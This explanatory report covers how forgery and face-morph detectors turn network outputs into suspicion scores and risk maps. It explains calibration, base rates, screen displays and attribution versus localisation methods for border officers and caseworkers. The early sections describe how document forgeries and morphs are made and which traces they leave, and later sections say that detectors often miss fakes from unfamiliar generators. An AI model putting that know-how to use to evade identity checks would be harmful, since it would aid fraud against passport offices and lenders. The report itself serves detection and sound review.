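# Explaining AI suspicion scores and risk maps to people who check documents and faces

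## The decisions, the people who make them and the help they are given

Forgery detectors are computer models trained to tell genuine identity documents and face photographs from altered or artificial ones. Passport offices, border agencies and lenders can run them on the passports, certificates and portraits that people submit. A detector usually returns a suspicion score, a number on its own scale that rises the more an item looks like a forgery. Some systems also give a reason in words or a risk map, which is a coloured overlay marking the parts of the image that the system rates as suspicious. A human reviewer then decides what to do with the item and the person who presented it.

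A traveller hands her passport to an officer at an airport booth. A detector flags the passport photo, and the officer's screen shows 0.83 and a red patch over the mouth. With a queue waiting, the officer has to decide whether to let her through or send her for a further check, but the screen doesn't explain why the photo was flagged. The patch may cover pixels that were smudged when somebody blended two people's mouths, or a scar that is in the photo but not on the traveller's face. It could also mark a retouched blemish, a bad print, or a region that strongly affects the model's output for every face. The score of 0.83 doesn't necessarily mean an 83% chance of forgery.

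### What a detector may be checking

The officer's job is difficult partly because "suspicious" can mean that somebody has altered the document, that the face image is a blend or a fabrication, or that the photo shows someone other than the person at the booth.

Alterations to a document leave traces that depend on the forger's tools. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (Das, Kumar C and Ramachandra, 2026), a survey of identity-document forgery, starts with the crudest case, in which a forger erases a field in basic editing software and types a new one. The new text often has the wrong font weight or spacing, and the background pattern breaks around it. A forger who copies a portrait or field from another document of the same type gets the typography right, but the pasted region can have a visible edge or fine-grained image noise that differs from its surroundings. A photographed screen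 shows moiré, the rippling pattern that appears when two grids of pixels interfere, and a printed copy shows the printer's dots. AI editing tools match font and background much better. They may still leave irregularities in the local noise, though good reprinting and lamination can suppress some of these. A document produced entirely by a generative model is harder still to detect, because it contains no altered region for a map to mark. The checker has to look for layout mistakes or fields that contradict one another.

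The question about the face image mostly concerns morphs, which are face images blended from two people so that both can pass as the owner. *Face Morphing Attack Generation & Detection* (Venkatesh, Ramachandra and colleagues, 2020) describes how a criminal uses one. An accomplice applies for a passport with the blended photo, the passport officer approves it because it resembles the applicant, and the criminal then travels on the passport. The older way of making morphs marks points on the eyes, nose and mouth of both faces and warps them to an average position. Pixels that fail to line up produce ghosting and double edges. Morphs made by neural networks have no double edges but are prone to geometric distortion.

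According to *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), such traces tend to appear in the irises, nostrils, lips and eyebrows (Ngan and Grother, 2025). A patch over the mouth is therefore at least in a plausible place. The guide also warns that retouching the photo, or printing and rescanning it, can remove the traces partly or completely.

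Software can look for a morph in two ways. A single-image detector examines only the suspect photo for traces of morphing. A differential detector compares it with a second, trusted photo, such as one just taken at a border gate. Ngan and Grother report that single-image detectors work well on morphs made with the same software as their training examples and often very poorly on morphs from other software, while differential detectors perform more consistently. A person can also compare the two photos. One of the guide's illustrations shows a morph with a scar above the lip, inherited from one contributor, beside a live photo of the other contributor, who has no scar. Such a difference can still mislead, because a person may have acquired a scar after the first photo, had it removed, or covered it with make-up.

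Face matching means judging by resemblance, not signs of tampering, whether two face images (or an image and a live person) show the same person. A matching algorithm returns a similarity score, which is high for two photos of one person and low for photos of different people. Ngan and Grother note that a score between the usual ranges may point to a morph, but ten years of ageing, plastic surgery or a poor selfie will lower a score too. A high similarity score is reassuring, whereas a high suspicion score is a warning, which matters if both appear on one screen.

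The three answers can differ for a single passport:

| What the traveller presents | Has someone altered the document? | Is the face image manipulated? | Do photo and traveller match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A genuine passport borrowed from a look-alike | No | No | No, though they may seem to |
| A stolen passport with the traveller's own photo substituted | Yes | No | Yes |
| A genuine passport that carries a morph | No | Yes | They seem to, for both contributors |

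The state printed the passport in the last row, so its paper, ink and binding are genuine. An officer who takes the red patch to mean "forged document" may inspect the binding and the security printing, find nothing wrong, and clear the traveller for the wrong reason.

### The people who decide

The officer at the booth is a first-line border guard, who has very little time to study a document. INTERPOL's *FIELDS database*, a page about a reference tool for border officers, gives the time for judging a document as "only seconds". The whole encounter is somewhat longer, since registering a traveller in the European Union's new Entry/Exit System takes 70 seconds on average at full capacity, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU border system replaces passport stamps with biometrics* (2026). *Analyzing Human Observer Ability in Morphing Attack Detection* (Godage, Løvåsdal and colleagues,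 2022) lists a basic document examination among the first-line officer's tasks, along with a basic facial comparison, a short interview and database checks.

The officer can refer to the Quick Check Card, which INTERPOL's *FIELDS Database* (2022) describes as a "visual decision aid". It shows a model of the document under inspection and highlights the security features to check. Document experts choose those features in advance from known alerts and weaknesses. A risk map also shows the officer where to look, but an AI model computes a new one for each image, and no expert has looked at it before the officer does.

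First-line officers are trained to notice a problem and pass it on. *Document examination at the first line*, a set of slides from the European border agency Frontex, tells officers to base suspicion on evidence in the document and to refer anything doubtful to the second line or a document expert. A score on its own fits poorly with that advice, because the officer cannot find it in the document.

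The European Union's Schengen Borders Code (2016), its rulebook for external borders, defines a second-line check as a further check that may take place away from the point where officers check everyone. Second-line officers see fewer people and have more time for each. Frontex's *Training activities in the field of security documents and identity* (2024) describes an advanced course, held in sessions of about two weeks, that teaches these officers to establish a document's status conclusively. The levels above them are specialists, whose course requires at least five years of experience, and forensic experts. Biometric Update's *Frontex updates document fraud detection system with new technical standards* reports that examiners can also consult a shared archive of genuine and fraudulent documents, which European states have used since 1998.

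Second-line officers can also gather new evidence. After a differential detector flags a document photo, Ngan and Grother suggest taking a fresh, good-quality photo of the traveller and running the comparison again. If the new score falls below the threshold, the document photo may well be genuine. Officers still can't reliably spot morphs by eye. EINSTEIN Consortium's *The Morphing Attack* (2026) summarises a large test in which border guards averaged about 65% accuracy.

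Caseworkers who handle passports, visas and residence permits work from an application, much of the time without seeing the applicant in person. They have more time, however, and often have earlier records of the applicant. For a passport renewal, Ngan and Grother recommend retrieving every earlier photo of the claimed identity and comparing the new one with each. If doubt remains, the office can reject the photo and ask the applicant to come in for a supervised one. Training for these caseworkers can be light. The course that Frontex offered to visa staff at embassies in June 2024 lasted four days, with the stated aim of raising awareness.

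A loan caseworker at a bank may have less to work with than any of them. The document often arrives as an upload, so the caseworker cannot feel the raised print or hold the card under ultraviolet light, and many remote checks cannot read the chip. Reference material and training depend on the lender. Das and colleagues cite 2024 alerts from US authorities about criminals using generative AI to fake identity documents for bank and loan fraud, and an underground site that sold fake passports and driving licences for about $15 each.

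A judge considers the same image much later, usually through the testimony of document and face examiners. Godage and colleagues list giving evidence in court among these examiners' tasks. The judge has far more time than the border guard, and the reference material is whatever the parties and their experts put on the record. Judges are trained in law and seldom in image forensics. The court also has to consider how much more probable the finding is if the photo is forged than if it is genuine, which is a different question from the officer's.

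### False alarms, misses and how rare forgeries are

Detectors make two kinds of error. A false alarm is a genuine item that the detector flags as forged, and a miss is a forged item that it passes as genuine. The detector flags items that score above a set threshold, so raising the threshold produces fewer false alarms and more misses.

The people who set thresholds consider staffing as well as fraud. In one of Ngan and Grother's scenarios, a passport agency picks a threshold that keeps each day's false alarms within the number its review team can investigate. An officer who receives a flag from that system may not know that the agency chose the threshold partly to limit the team's workload.

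How often a flag is right depends heavily on the base rate, the share of forged items among all the items checked. At borders this share seems to be tiny. The Entry/Exit System had screened around 110 million travellers by the summer of 2026, and officers had stopped a little over 400 with counterfeit documents, or about four per million, according to Biometric Update's *EES faces fresh political pressure despite security gains*. Forged passports are rare even among people whom officers turn away. *EES quarterly report Q1 2026* (2026), from eu-LISA, the agency that runs the system, gives false travel documents as the ground for 142 of 19,985 refusals. These figures include only detected forgeries, so the true rate is higher by an unknown amount. Ngan and Grother say that nobody knows how common morphs are.

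When morphs are rare, most of the flags an officer at the booth sees can be false, even if the detector is good by current standards. Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* reports that one of the best differential detectors in NIST's tests catches roughly 72% of morphs while flagging one genuine photo in a hundred. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 in every 100,000 photos are morphs. The detector would flag about 7 of the 10 morphs and about 1,000 of the 99,990 genuine photos, so roughly one flag in 140 would be correct.

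An officer can rely on such a detector too much or too little. Overreliance means following the system when it is wrong, for example by treating all 1,000 of those travellers as suspects. Underreliance means rejecting the system when it is right. Officers can easily fall into this habit after a hundred false alarms in a row, and they then let the seven morphs through with everyone else.

Risk maps are supposed to give the officer grounds for telling the seven from the thousand. A score for the whole image cannot do that because, as Das and colleagues point out, it does not show which region was manipulated. Two kinds of map have similar names and look alike on a screen. An attribution map shows which regions most influenced the detector's output, while a localisation map comes from a model trained to mark the altered pixels or fields. Red over the mouth on an attribution map means that the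 mouth influenced the score, which can happen even if nobody altered it.

### Liking a map, understanding it and deciding better with it

To find out whether the red patches are worth having, the agency could ask its officers whether the maps are clear and whether they want to keep them, which measures satisfaction. It could test the officers on what a patch means, or ask them to predict how the detector will score a new photo, which measures understanding. Or it could give them photos it knows to be genuine or morphed, and count how many morphs they stop and how many genuine travellers they delay, with and without the map. Only this last test measures whether the map improves their decisions.

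An explanation can easily do well on one of the three and badly on another. Officers may well like a crisp patch over the mouth because it looks like a finding. But if the patches are just as crisp on false alarms, the map will make officers surer of flags they should have doubted. An officer may also understand exactly what an attribution map is and still be unable to tell a blended lip from a badly printed one.

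A fair test of a map compares an officer's accuracy with the map to the same officer's accuracy with the score alone, because otherwise the map's measured benefit includes the benefit of the score. The test has to count both missed morphs and genuine travellers wrongly referred. An officer who refers every traveller never misses a morph, and because forgeries are so rare at a real border, an officer who lets everyone through is right nearly all the time. The test also has to include photos on which the detector is wrong, because otherwise an officer who simply follows the detector will appear skilled.

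### From the score to the consequence

A score affects the traveller through several steps. The detector computes the number, and the threshold turns it into a flag. The screen may add a map or a sentence of explanation. The reviewer decides, and an official consequence follows, which may be a further check, a rejected application, a refusal of entry or, much later, evidence in a trial. An error at any step can go uncorrected and affect the outcome. The detector may be wrong, the map may mark the wrong place, or the reviewer may misread a map that marks the right one.

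European law allows a refusal of entry only by a substantiated decision that states the precise reasons, according to the European Migration Network's *Ad Hoc Query on procedure of issuing decisions for refusal of entry*. The authority gives those reasons on a standard form, and the refusal takes effect immediately. The detector does not meet the requirement for precise reasons by itself, because "The system gave 0.83" is a poor reason to write on the form. To turn the traveller at the booth away over her photo, somebody has to look at the area under the red patch and say what is wrong with the mouth.

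## How a detector's output becomes a suspicion score

The 0.83 on the officer's screen was converted from another number, called the logit. A typical detector is a neural network, a program that passes an image's pixel values through many layers of weighted sums. The last layer produces the logit, a single number that can be far below or far above zero. A higher logit means that the image looks more like the forged examples the network was trained on. The logit has no unit, and a logit of 1.6 from one detector can't be compared with a logit of 1.6 from another.

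### From the raw output to a label

Developers usually squeeze the logit, z, into the range from 0 to 1 with the sigmoid function:

score = σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function converts a logit of 0 to a score of 0.50, 1.6 to 0.83, and 2.2 to 0.90. It keeps images in the same order, so it adds no information about which is more suspicious.

Other networks have two outputs, one for "forged" (z_F) and one for "genuine" (z_G). The softmax function turns the pair into two shares that add up to 1, and the share for "forged" is the suspicion score:

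score = e^(z_F) / (e^(z_F) + e^(z_G))

With two classes this equals σ(z_F − z_G), the sigmoid of the difference. Outputs of 2.6 and 1.0 therefore also give 0.83.

The last step compares the score with a threshold and prints "forged" if the score is higher. *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated* (Yang, Goenawan and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.5 as the usual default. *Real-Anchored Complementary Evidence for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) instead describes how to set the threshold from a limit on false alarms, without using any forgeries. The developers score 5,000 authentic images and set the threshold at the 4,751st lowest score, which leaves about 5% of the images above it. The false alarm rate will stay near 5% only if later genuine images resemble those 5,000. A threshold set on clean studio portraits may flag far more than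 5% of genuine passport photos that are worn or rescanned.

Thresholds for face matching depend on the calibration images in the same way. In *On the Use of Synthetic Data for Threshold Calibration in Face Recognition*, Apila (2026) looked for the similarity score that only 0.1% of pairs of different people would exceed on one face-matching network. The threshold was 0.492 with one set of synthetic faces and 0.640 with another, so a pair that scores 0.55 is a match under the first and a mismatch under the second. Apila notes that European rules set accuracy targets for the central Entry/Exit System but do not specify how member states should set thresholds for their own checks.

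Some suspicion scores are numbers that a model writes out as text, with no sigmoid involved. In *Validation-Guided Prompt Selection for Differential Morphing Attack Detection*, Ramachandra and Li (2026) gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model that accepts images and text, a trusted photo and a document photo, and told it to write a "morph risk score" from 0 to 100. They asked three times per pair and kept the highest score. They state that this score is not a calibrated probability and use it only for ranking and for setting thresholds. The results depended heavily on how the instructions were worded. The model missed 19% of morphs with the best of 50 machine-written versions and 70% with a version written by hand.

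*TrustPaper for forged PDF with Issuer Fingerprints* (2026) describes a document score based on hand-built rules. A file made with software that the issuer does not use gets 70 points, while a weaker sign, such as one extra redefined object, gets 45, which is too few to flag the document by itself. A loan caseworker who sees "83" in three different products may be seeing three unrelated quantities.

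### A pair that is "55% similar" and does not match

A percent sign can mislead even when the arithmetic behind it is simple. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, showed volunteers pairs of faces together with the output of a face-matching network called FaceNet. The network computes a distance between two faces, from 0 to 1, and labels the pair a mismatch if the distance is above 0.40. The researchers thought a similarity would be easier to understand than a distance, so they displayed this instead:

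similarity = 1 − distance, shown as a percentage

After the conversion, the dividing line between a match and a mismatch is 60%. A pair at distance 0.45 appears as "55% similar", and the network labels it a mismatch. A reviewer who assumes that anything over 50% is a match will mistake this pair for one. The score also doesn't mean there is a 55% chance that the photos show the same person. The network was right on 92.9% of the study's pairs, but that figure covers all the pairs together and doesn't measure how reliable the result is for this one.

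The percentage can help a reviewer who knows the cut-off, because the network's wrong answers tended to fall close to it. Scores of 55% and 62% are therefore both worth a second look. The group used the same conversion in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026). Showing the percentage beside the label made volunteers only about one percentage point more accurate in the first study.

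### When 0.9 does mean 90%

A suspicion score is calibrated if, among all the items that receive a score p, a share p really are forged:

P(forged | score = p) = p

If a calibrated detector gives 100 photos a score of 0.9, about 90 of them will be forgeries. The sigmoid doesn't guarantee this, because it turns any input into a number between 0 and 1 that looks like a probability.

To check calibration, developers score items whose true status they know and group them by score into bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2. They then draw a reliability diagram, which plots the share of forged items in each bin against the bin's average score. A calibrated detector's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it mean that the scores are too high.

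The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average gap between the two quantities, weighted by the number of items in each bin:

ECE = Σ (items in bin / all items) × |share forged in bin − average score in bin|

Suppose a test uses 1,000 photos. Five hundred have an average score of 0.10, and 10% of them are forged, so the gap is zero. Another 300 average 0.60, and 45% are forged, a gap of 0.15. The last 200 average 0.90, and 70% are forged, a gap of 0.20. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.085. An officer who reads the scores in the top group as probabilities overestimates the chance of forgery by an average of 20 percentage points, more than twice the ECE.

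Neural networks tend to miss the diagonal because their scores are too close to 0 or 1. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) traces part of this to training. Training reduces a penalty that keeps shrinking as the scores of correctly classified images approach 0 or 1. Once the network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, training can still reduce the penalty by making the scores more extreme, and new images then get extreme scores too.

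Models that state their confidence in words or figures can have the same fault. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that stated confidence exceeded accuracy by up to 29 percentage points among the models tested in June 2026, but by almost nothing in the best models tested in July.

The standard repair is temperature scaling. Developers leave the network as it is and divide every logit by one number, the temperature T, before applying the sigmoid:

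calibrated score = σ(z / T)

Developers can correct an overconfident detector by dividing its raw output, the logit, by a number T before converting it to a score. They choose the T that fits best on labelled images kept out of training. With T = 2, a logit of 2.2 gives a score of 0.75 instead of 0.90. Guo and colleagues tried this on a network that sorts photos into 100 categories, and its expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, fell from 16.5% to 1.3%.

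Temperature scaling keeps the images ranked in the same order, so it makes a detector no better at telling forgeries from genuine items. With a temperature of 2, an agency that flags everything above 0.90 would have to lower its threshold to 0.75 to flag the same items. The method also leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged, so it can't fix a detector whose scores are all too high. For that, developers can use Platt scaling, σ(az + b), in which the constant b shifts every logit up or down.

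A detector can be well calibrated and still be useless. If one person in a thousand carries a forgery, a detector that gives every traveller a score of 0.001 is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish forgeries from genuine documents. A reviewer also needs the score to differ between right and wrong answers, but the difference can be very small. In *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*, Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026) tested 95 detectors on phone videos filmed in people's homes. The detectors' average confidence was 0.815 when they were right and 0.798 when they were wrong.

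### Forgeries unlike the training data

Temperature scaling and similar methods rely on future images resembling the ones used to fit them, but forgers have no reason to keep their forgeries similar to earlier ones.

*The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (Biswas, 2026) tested a detector trained on face swaps. Its scores were calibrated on fakes from six familiar generators, and the same calibration was then applied to fakes from 21 generators, 15 of them new to it. The paper measured how well the detector recognised each generator's fakes by the AUC, the probability that a random fake scores higher than a random genuine image (0.5 is chance). The average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.033 for generators with an AUC above 0.85, but 0.451 for those with an AUC below 0.60.

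About 83% of the test images were fake, so scores that were too high could account for at most about 0.17 of the 0.451 error. Most of the error must have come from fakes with scores that were too low. Yang and colleagues describe the same pattern in detectors of AI-generated images: fakes from unfamiliar generators lack the flaws that the detector learned to look for, so it tends to classify them as real. A border officer checking a morph made with new software is therefore more likely to see a score that is too low than one that is too high.

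Biswas could repair the calibration with about 100 labelled examples from the new generator. For the generator PixArt, refitting cut the ECE from 0.51 to 0.02. But the detector's AUC on PixArt was 0.43, slightly worse than guessing, and refitting can't make it better at telling fakes from real images. The new scores are well calibrated mainly because they stay close to the overall share of fakes. An agency that encounters a new morphing tool for the first time also doesn't have 100 labelled examples of its output.

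Poor image quality can also worsen calibration. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that one detector had an ECE of 0.03 to 0.09 on most of its test sets, but 0.479 on a set of degraded images that were mostly fakes.

### How the base rate changes what a flag or a score means

Calibration can also fail when the forgeries are of a familiar kind but much rarer than they were in the test. The flag counts in the earlier example of morphs at the border show how much the base rate matters.

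Imagine 100,000 travellers, of whom 100 carry forged items. The detector catches 90% of forgeries and falsely flags 1% of genuine items. It flags 90 of the 100 forgeries and misses 10. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 genuine items, which is 999. That makes 1,089 flags, of which 90 are right, or about 8%. The general formula is:

share of flags that are right = (b × c) / (b × c + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the base rate, c the share of forgeries caught and f the share of genuine items falsely flagged.

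Now suppose one item in ten is forged. The same detector flags 9,000 of the 10,000 forgeries and 900 of the 90,000 genuine items, so about 91% of its 9,900 flags are correct. But a pass is less reassuring, because about one unflagged traveller in 90 carries a forgery, compared with about one in 9,900 in the first group.

The second group's base rate of one in ten is plausible, since a second-line office that saw only the travellers flagged in the first example would face a base rate of 8%. For the first line, one in a thousand is probably much too high, given how few counterfeits officers find. The 90% catch rate is also generous. The image detector in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* caught 58% of fakes with false alarms held at 1%.

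The same arithmetic applies to a score. Yang and colleagues show that a detector's logit has the share of fakes in its training data built into it, so developers who train on equal numbers of real and fake images have in effect assumed a base rate of 50%. Take a detector that is perfectly calibrated under those conditions. Its score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that the item is forged, starting from even odds. If one item in ten is forged, the starting odds are 1 to 9, and the same 0.9 means a 50% chance of forgery. If one in a thousand is forged, it means a chance of just under 1%. (The factor of 9 is a likelihood ratio, the quantity a court would want.)

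An agency that knew its base rate could correct for this by subtracting a constant from every logit, about 6.9 in the last case. Almost every score would then be close to zero, which would be accurate but not very helpful for deciding whom to send to second-line inspection.

*Who Wrote This?* (2026), about detectors of AI-written text, likewise points out that the meaning of a "98% AI-generated" score depends on the share of machine-written essays assumed in the detector's calibration.

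### What to put on the screen

The reviewer sees this only if someone designs the screen to show it. The examples below use the detector that catches 90% of forgeries and flags 1% of genuine items, with an invented threshold of 0.80.

| Display | Example | What it reveals | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | "Suspicious" | Which side of the threshold the item is on | How close it was, and how often such labels are wrong |
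| Percentage | "83%" | How the item ranks among others scored by the same detector | What it is a percentage of, and where the threshold is |
| Traffic light | Amber | Which of three bands the score is in | Where the two cuts are, and differences within a band |
| Natural frequency | "Of 12 travellers flagged, about 1 carries a forgery" | How often a flag is right, given the base rate | How strong this particular score is, and how uncertain the base rate is |
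| Score with error rates | "0.83, threshold 0.80. Misses 10% of forgeries, flags 1% of genuine items" | The margin over the threshold, and the detector's record in tests | The base rate, and so how often a flag is right |

The percentage is the hardest format to defend. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025), a collection of design guidance, advises designers to know what their confidence values mean before deciding how to present them. An uncalibrated 0.83 doesn't meet that standard, and printing it as "83%" encourages people to read it as a probability, which it isn't. The same guidance suggests verbal categories where designers have to show confidence, and numbers for people who expect statistical information. That would give the first-line officer a label or a traffic light, and the forensic examiner a score. But whoever set the thresholds for the label or light would already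 have made much of the officer's decision.

A natural frequency comes closest to what the officer wants to know, but it is only as accurate as the base rate used to calculate it, and the base rate for morphs is unknown. If one photo in 10,000 is a morph instead of one in 1,000, "about 1 in 12" becomes about 1 in 110. An agency could show both figures and admit that it doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

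Error rates avoid that guess, because developers can measure them without knowing how common forgeries are. They still depend on the threshold, and *FD-MAD* (2026), which describes a morph detector, follows a common practice by giving the false-alarm rate twice, once with misses held at 1% and once with misses held at 20%. Error rates also depend on the material, and *IdeaLens* (2026), on detecting AI-written text, reports the false-alarm rate observed on each new set of human documents instead of assuming that the original rate still holds. *Detecting music deepfakes is easy but actually hard* (2024) suggests also giving the public the detector's calibration curve, so that anyone can look up what a score has meant in practice. A document expert or a court could use such a curve, though few officers could with a queue waiting.

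People who see an error rate also need to know how many items it was measured on. Ramachandra and Li's best instructions produced no false alarms, which on a screen would read "flags 0% of genuine photos", but their test contained only 40 genuine pairs. A detector that falsely flags 7% of genuine photos would have about a one in twenty chance of making no mistakes on 40 of them, and it would stop about 7,000 of the 99,900 genuine travellers in the example.

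## How a risk map is made, and whether it points at the forgery

A risk map is either an attribution map, which software derives from a finished detector, or a localisation map, which needs a model trained on forgeries with known edits.

### Working backwards from the score

Researchers developed most attribution methods for networks that recognise dogs, cars and household objects, and forgery specialists borrowed them later. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced the class activation map, which is a good one to start with because its arithmetic is exact. It applies to convolutional networks, whose layers slide small filters across an image. Each filter in the last of these layers responds to one pattern and produces a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers that are high where the pattern appears. The network adds up the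 cells of each feature map, multiplies each total by a learned weight, and adds the results to get the logit, the raw output behind the score:

logit = Σ_k w_k × (Σ_xy f_k(x,y))

Here f_k(x,y) is the value of feature map k at grid position (x,y), and w_k is its weight. Since this is all multiplication and addition, the order of the sums can change:

logit = Σ_xy M(x,y), where M(x,y) = Σ_k w_k × f_k(x,y)

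M is the class activation map. Each cell is the contribution of one part of the image, and the cells add up to the logit.

Suppose a toy morph detector has two feature maps, each a three-by-three grid. One responds to ghosted edges and has a weight of 0.4. The other responds to natural skin texture and has a weight of −0.2.

| Row of the face (left, centre, right) | Ghosted edges | Natural skin texture | Class activation map |
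|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1 | −0.2, 0.4, −0.2 |
| Nose | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | −0.2, −0.2, −0.2 |
| Mouth | 1, 4, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.4, 1.6, 0.2 |

The nine cells in the last column add up to 1.6, which the sigmoid function turns into the 0.83 on the officer's screen. The centre of the mouth contributes 1.6 by itself, and the other eight cells add up to zero. A real network has hundreds of feature maps, often on a 14-by-14 grid.

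This only works if the network goes straight from the totals to the logit, and many detectors have further layers in between. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, got round that by using gradients. The gradient of a cell is the rate at which the logit changes when the cell's value rises slightly. Grad-CAM takes the average gradient over a feature map's Z cells as the weight of that map:

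α_k = (1/Z) × Σ_ij ∂y/∂A^k_ij

where y is the logit and A^k_ij is cell (i,j) of feature map k. The risk map is then the weighted sum, with negative values set to zero:

L = max(0, Σ_k α_k × A^k)

In the toy detector, raising any ghosting cell by 0.1 raises the logit by 0.04, so every gradient in that feature map is 0.4, and Grad-CAM gives the same weights as before. In deeper networks, the gradients differ from cell to cell, and their average is an approximation.

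Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, so the officer sees the evidence against the photo but none of the evidence in its favour. In the toy map, five cells around the eyes and nose, where the skin looked natural, have negative values, and Grad-CAM leaves them blank.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works all the way back from the output to the pixels. It assigns the output an amount of "relevance", divides it among the neurons of the previous layer according to what each contributed, and repeats this layer by layer. Under one common rule, a neuron with relevance 1 passes 2 units to the inputs that excited it and −1 to the inputs that inhibited it, so the total remains 1. If two exciting inputs contributed 3 and 1, they receive 1.5 and 0.5 of the 2 units.

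Seibold, Hilsmann and Eisert adapted this method for morphs in *Focused LRP*. Ordinary LRP often marks parts of a morph that have no visible flaw, which they attribute to the complicated way the detector's final layers combine features. Focused LRP skips those layers. The last feature layer of their network is a 7-by-7 grid with 512 feature maps. At each of the 49 positions, they used the training images to pick the one feature map that best separates morphs from genuine faces. For a new photo, relevance starts at these 49 neurons, mostly at the strongly active ones, and flows back to the pixels.

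The resulting map marks typical traces of morphing even if the detector's final layers classify the photo as genuine. In one morph that the detector missed, ordinary LRP mostly marked the left eye, while Focused LRP marked flaws in the right eye and the nose. The evidence for this advantage is thin, consisting of three illustrated cases and the researchers' own inspection of others. The detector was unsure about only 6.1% of the test morphs, or roughly two dozen images.

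### Covering parts of the image and scoring it again

Grad-CAM and LRP need access to the detector's internals, which a vendor may refuse. Masking methods need only the score. They cover parts of the image, run the detector again and record how the score changes.

The best known is LIME, which *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced. LIME divides the image into segments, hides random combinations of them and scores each altered version. It then fits a simple formula to the results:

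score ≈ b_0 + b_1 z_1 + … + b_d z_d

where z_i is 1 if segment i is visible and 0 if it is hidden. Versions close to the original image count for more in the fit. The coefficients b_i become the map, so a value of 0.30 for the mouth means that leaving it visible adds about 0.30 to the score.

The map depends heavily on how the software divides the image into segments. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, applied LIME to a network that sorts scanned pages into types such as invoices and forms. Standard software groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour, which suits a photo of a dog on a lawn but breaks up the layout of a printed page. LIME's results can also vary between runs, so a loan caseworker who asked for the map twice could get two different maps of the same payslip. To measure this, they ran LIME repeatedly on the same page and compared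 how it ranked the segments, with 1 meaning the same order every time. Agreement was 0.43 with Quickshift and 0.79 with SLIC, both standard ways of dividing an image, and 0.93 with boxes drawn around the text.

Text boxes also revealed that the classifier relied partly on identification codes printed on the pages, a shortcut that the colour patches often hid. Even with text boxes, the simple formula accounted for only 56% of the variation in the classifier's output.

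Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, do without segments and the fitted formula. RISE covers the image with thousands of random masks and gives each pixel the average score of the versions in which it stayed visible:

S(λ) ≈ (1 / (N × E[M])) × Σ_i f(I ⊙ M_i) × M_i(λ)

Here f is the detector's score, I the image, M_i one of the N masks, λ a pixel, E[M] the average mask value, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The software draws each mask as a small random grid, enlarges it with soft edges and shifts it at random, because masking single pixels can distort a network's output.

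Suppose the average score is 0.70 when the mouth is visible, 0.50 when an ear is visible, and 0.50 over all masks. Showing the ear doesn't change the average score, but the map still gives the ear a value of 0.50. The ear looks blank on the screen only because the software later rescales the map.

### Estimating where somebody changed the item

To train a localisation model, developers need forgeries whose edits they know exactly, which usually means making the forgeries themselves. Each training image comes with a mask that has a 1 for every altered pixel and a 0 for every other. The model gives each pixel a probability p of having been altered, and training reduces the average of this penalty:

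penalty = −[m × log p + (1 − m) × log(1 − p)]

where m is the mask value. A pixel with p = 0.9 costs 0.11 if somebody altered it and 2.30 if nobody did. Some models, such as one called TruFor, also produce a second map that indicates how reliable the first one is in each place.

Identity documents consist of fields, which are easier to target than pixels. *Field-Localized Forgery Detection for Digital Identity Documents* (Kumar, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) describes FLiD, a system that checks each field separately. One network finds and crops the portrait, name and dates. A second turns each crop into 576 numbers, which a small classifier uses to calculate the probability that the field is genuine. The document's score is the lowest of these probabilities.

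Suppose the portrait gets 0.92, the name 0.88, the expiry date 0.95 and the date of birth 0.21. The document gets the lowest score, 0.21, and the caseworker knows to check the date of birth. The average, 0.74, would hide the problem. But every additional field adds another chance of a false alarm. If five fields each have a false alarm rate of 5% and their errors are independent, about 23% of genuine documents will have at least one flagged field.

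Kumar and colleagues tested FLiD on FantasyID, a collection based on 362 invented identity documents. The AUC, for which 0.5 is chance, was 0.83 for swapped portraits and 0.93 for edited text. A network trained on images of whole documents did no better than chance. But FLiD isn't accurate enough to work alone, because it flagged 43% of the genuine portraits when its miss rate was held at 10%.

For edited text, most of the remaining error came from imprecise cropping. At the threshold where false alarms and misses are equally common, both rates were about 1% with hand-drawn crops, 18% with automatic crops and 36% with one loose box around all the text. FLiD also doesn't mark which part of a field was edited, and Kumar and colleagues leave finer maps to future work. TruFor, which can mark individual pixels but was trained on ordinary photos, was 5 to 15 percentage points less accurate than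 FLiD at telling forged documents from genuine ones.

The two kinds of map also differ in what they should look like on a genuine item and in how they can mislead:

| | Attribution map | Localisation map |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of red over the mouth | The mouth influenced the score | The model estimates that somebody altered the mouth |
| What developers need | A finished detector | Forgeries with known edits |
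| Ideal result on a genuine item | The regions that influenced the score, whatever they are | A blank map |
| A way to mislead | Correctly marking a harmless scar that raised the score | Missing an edit made with an unfamiliar tool |

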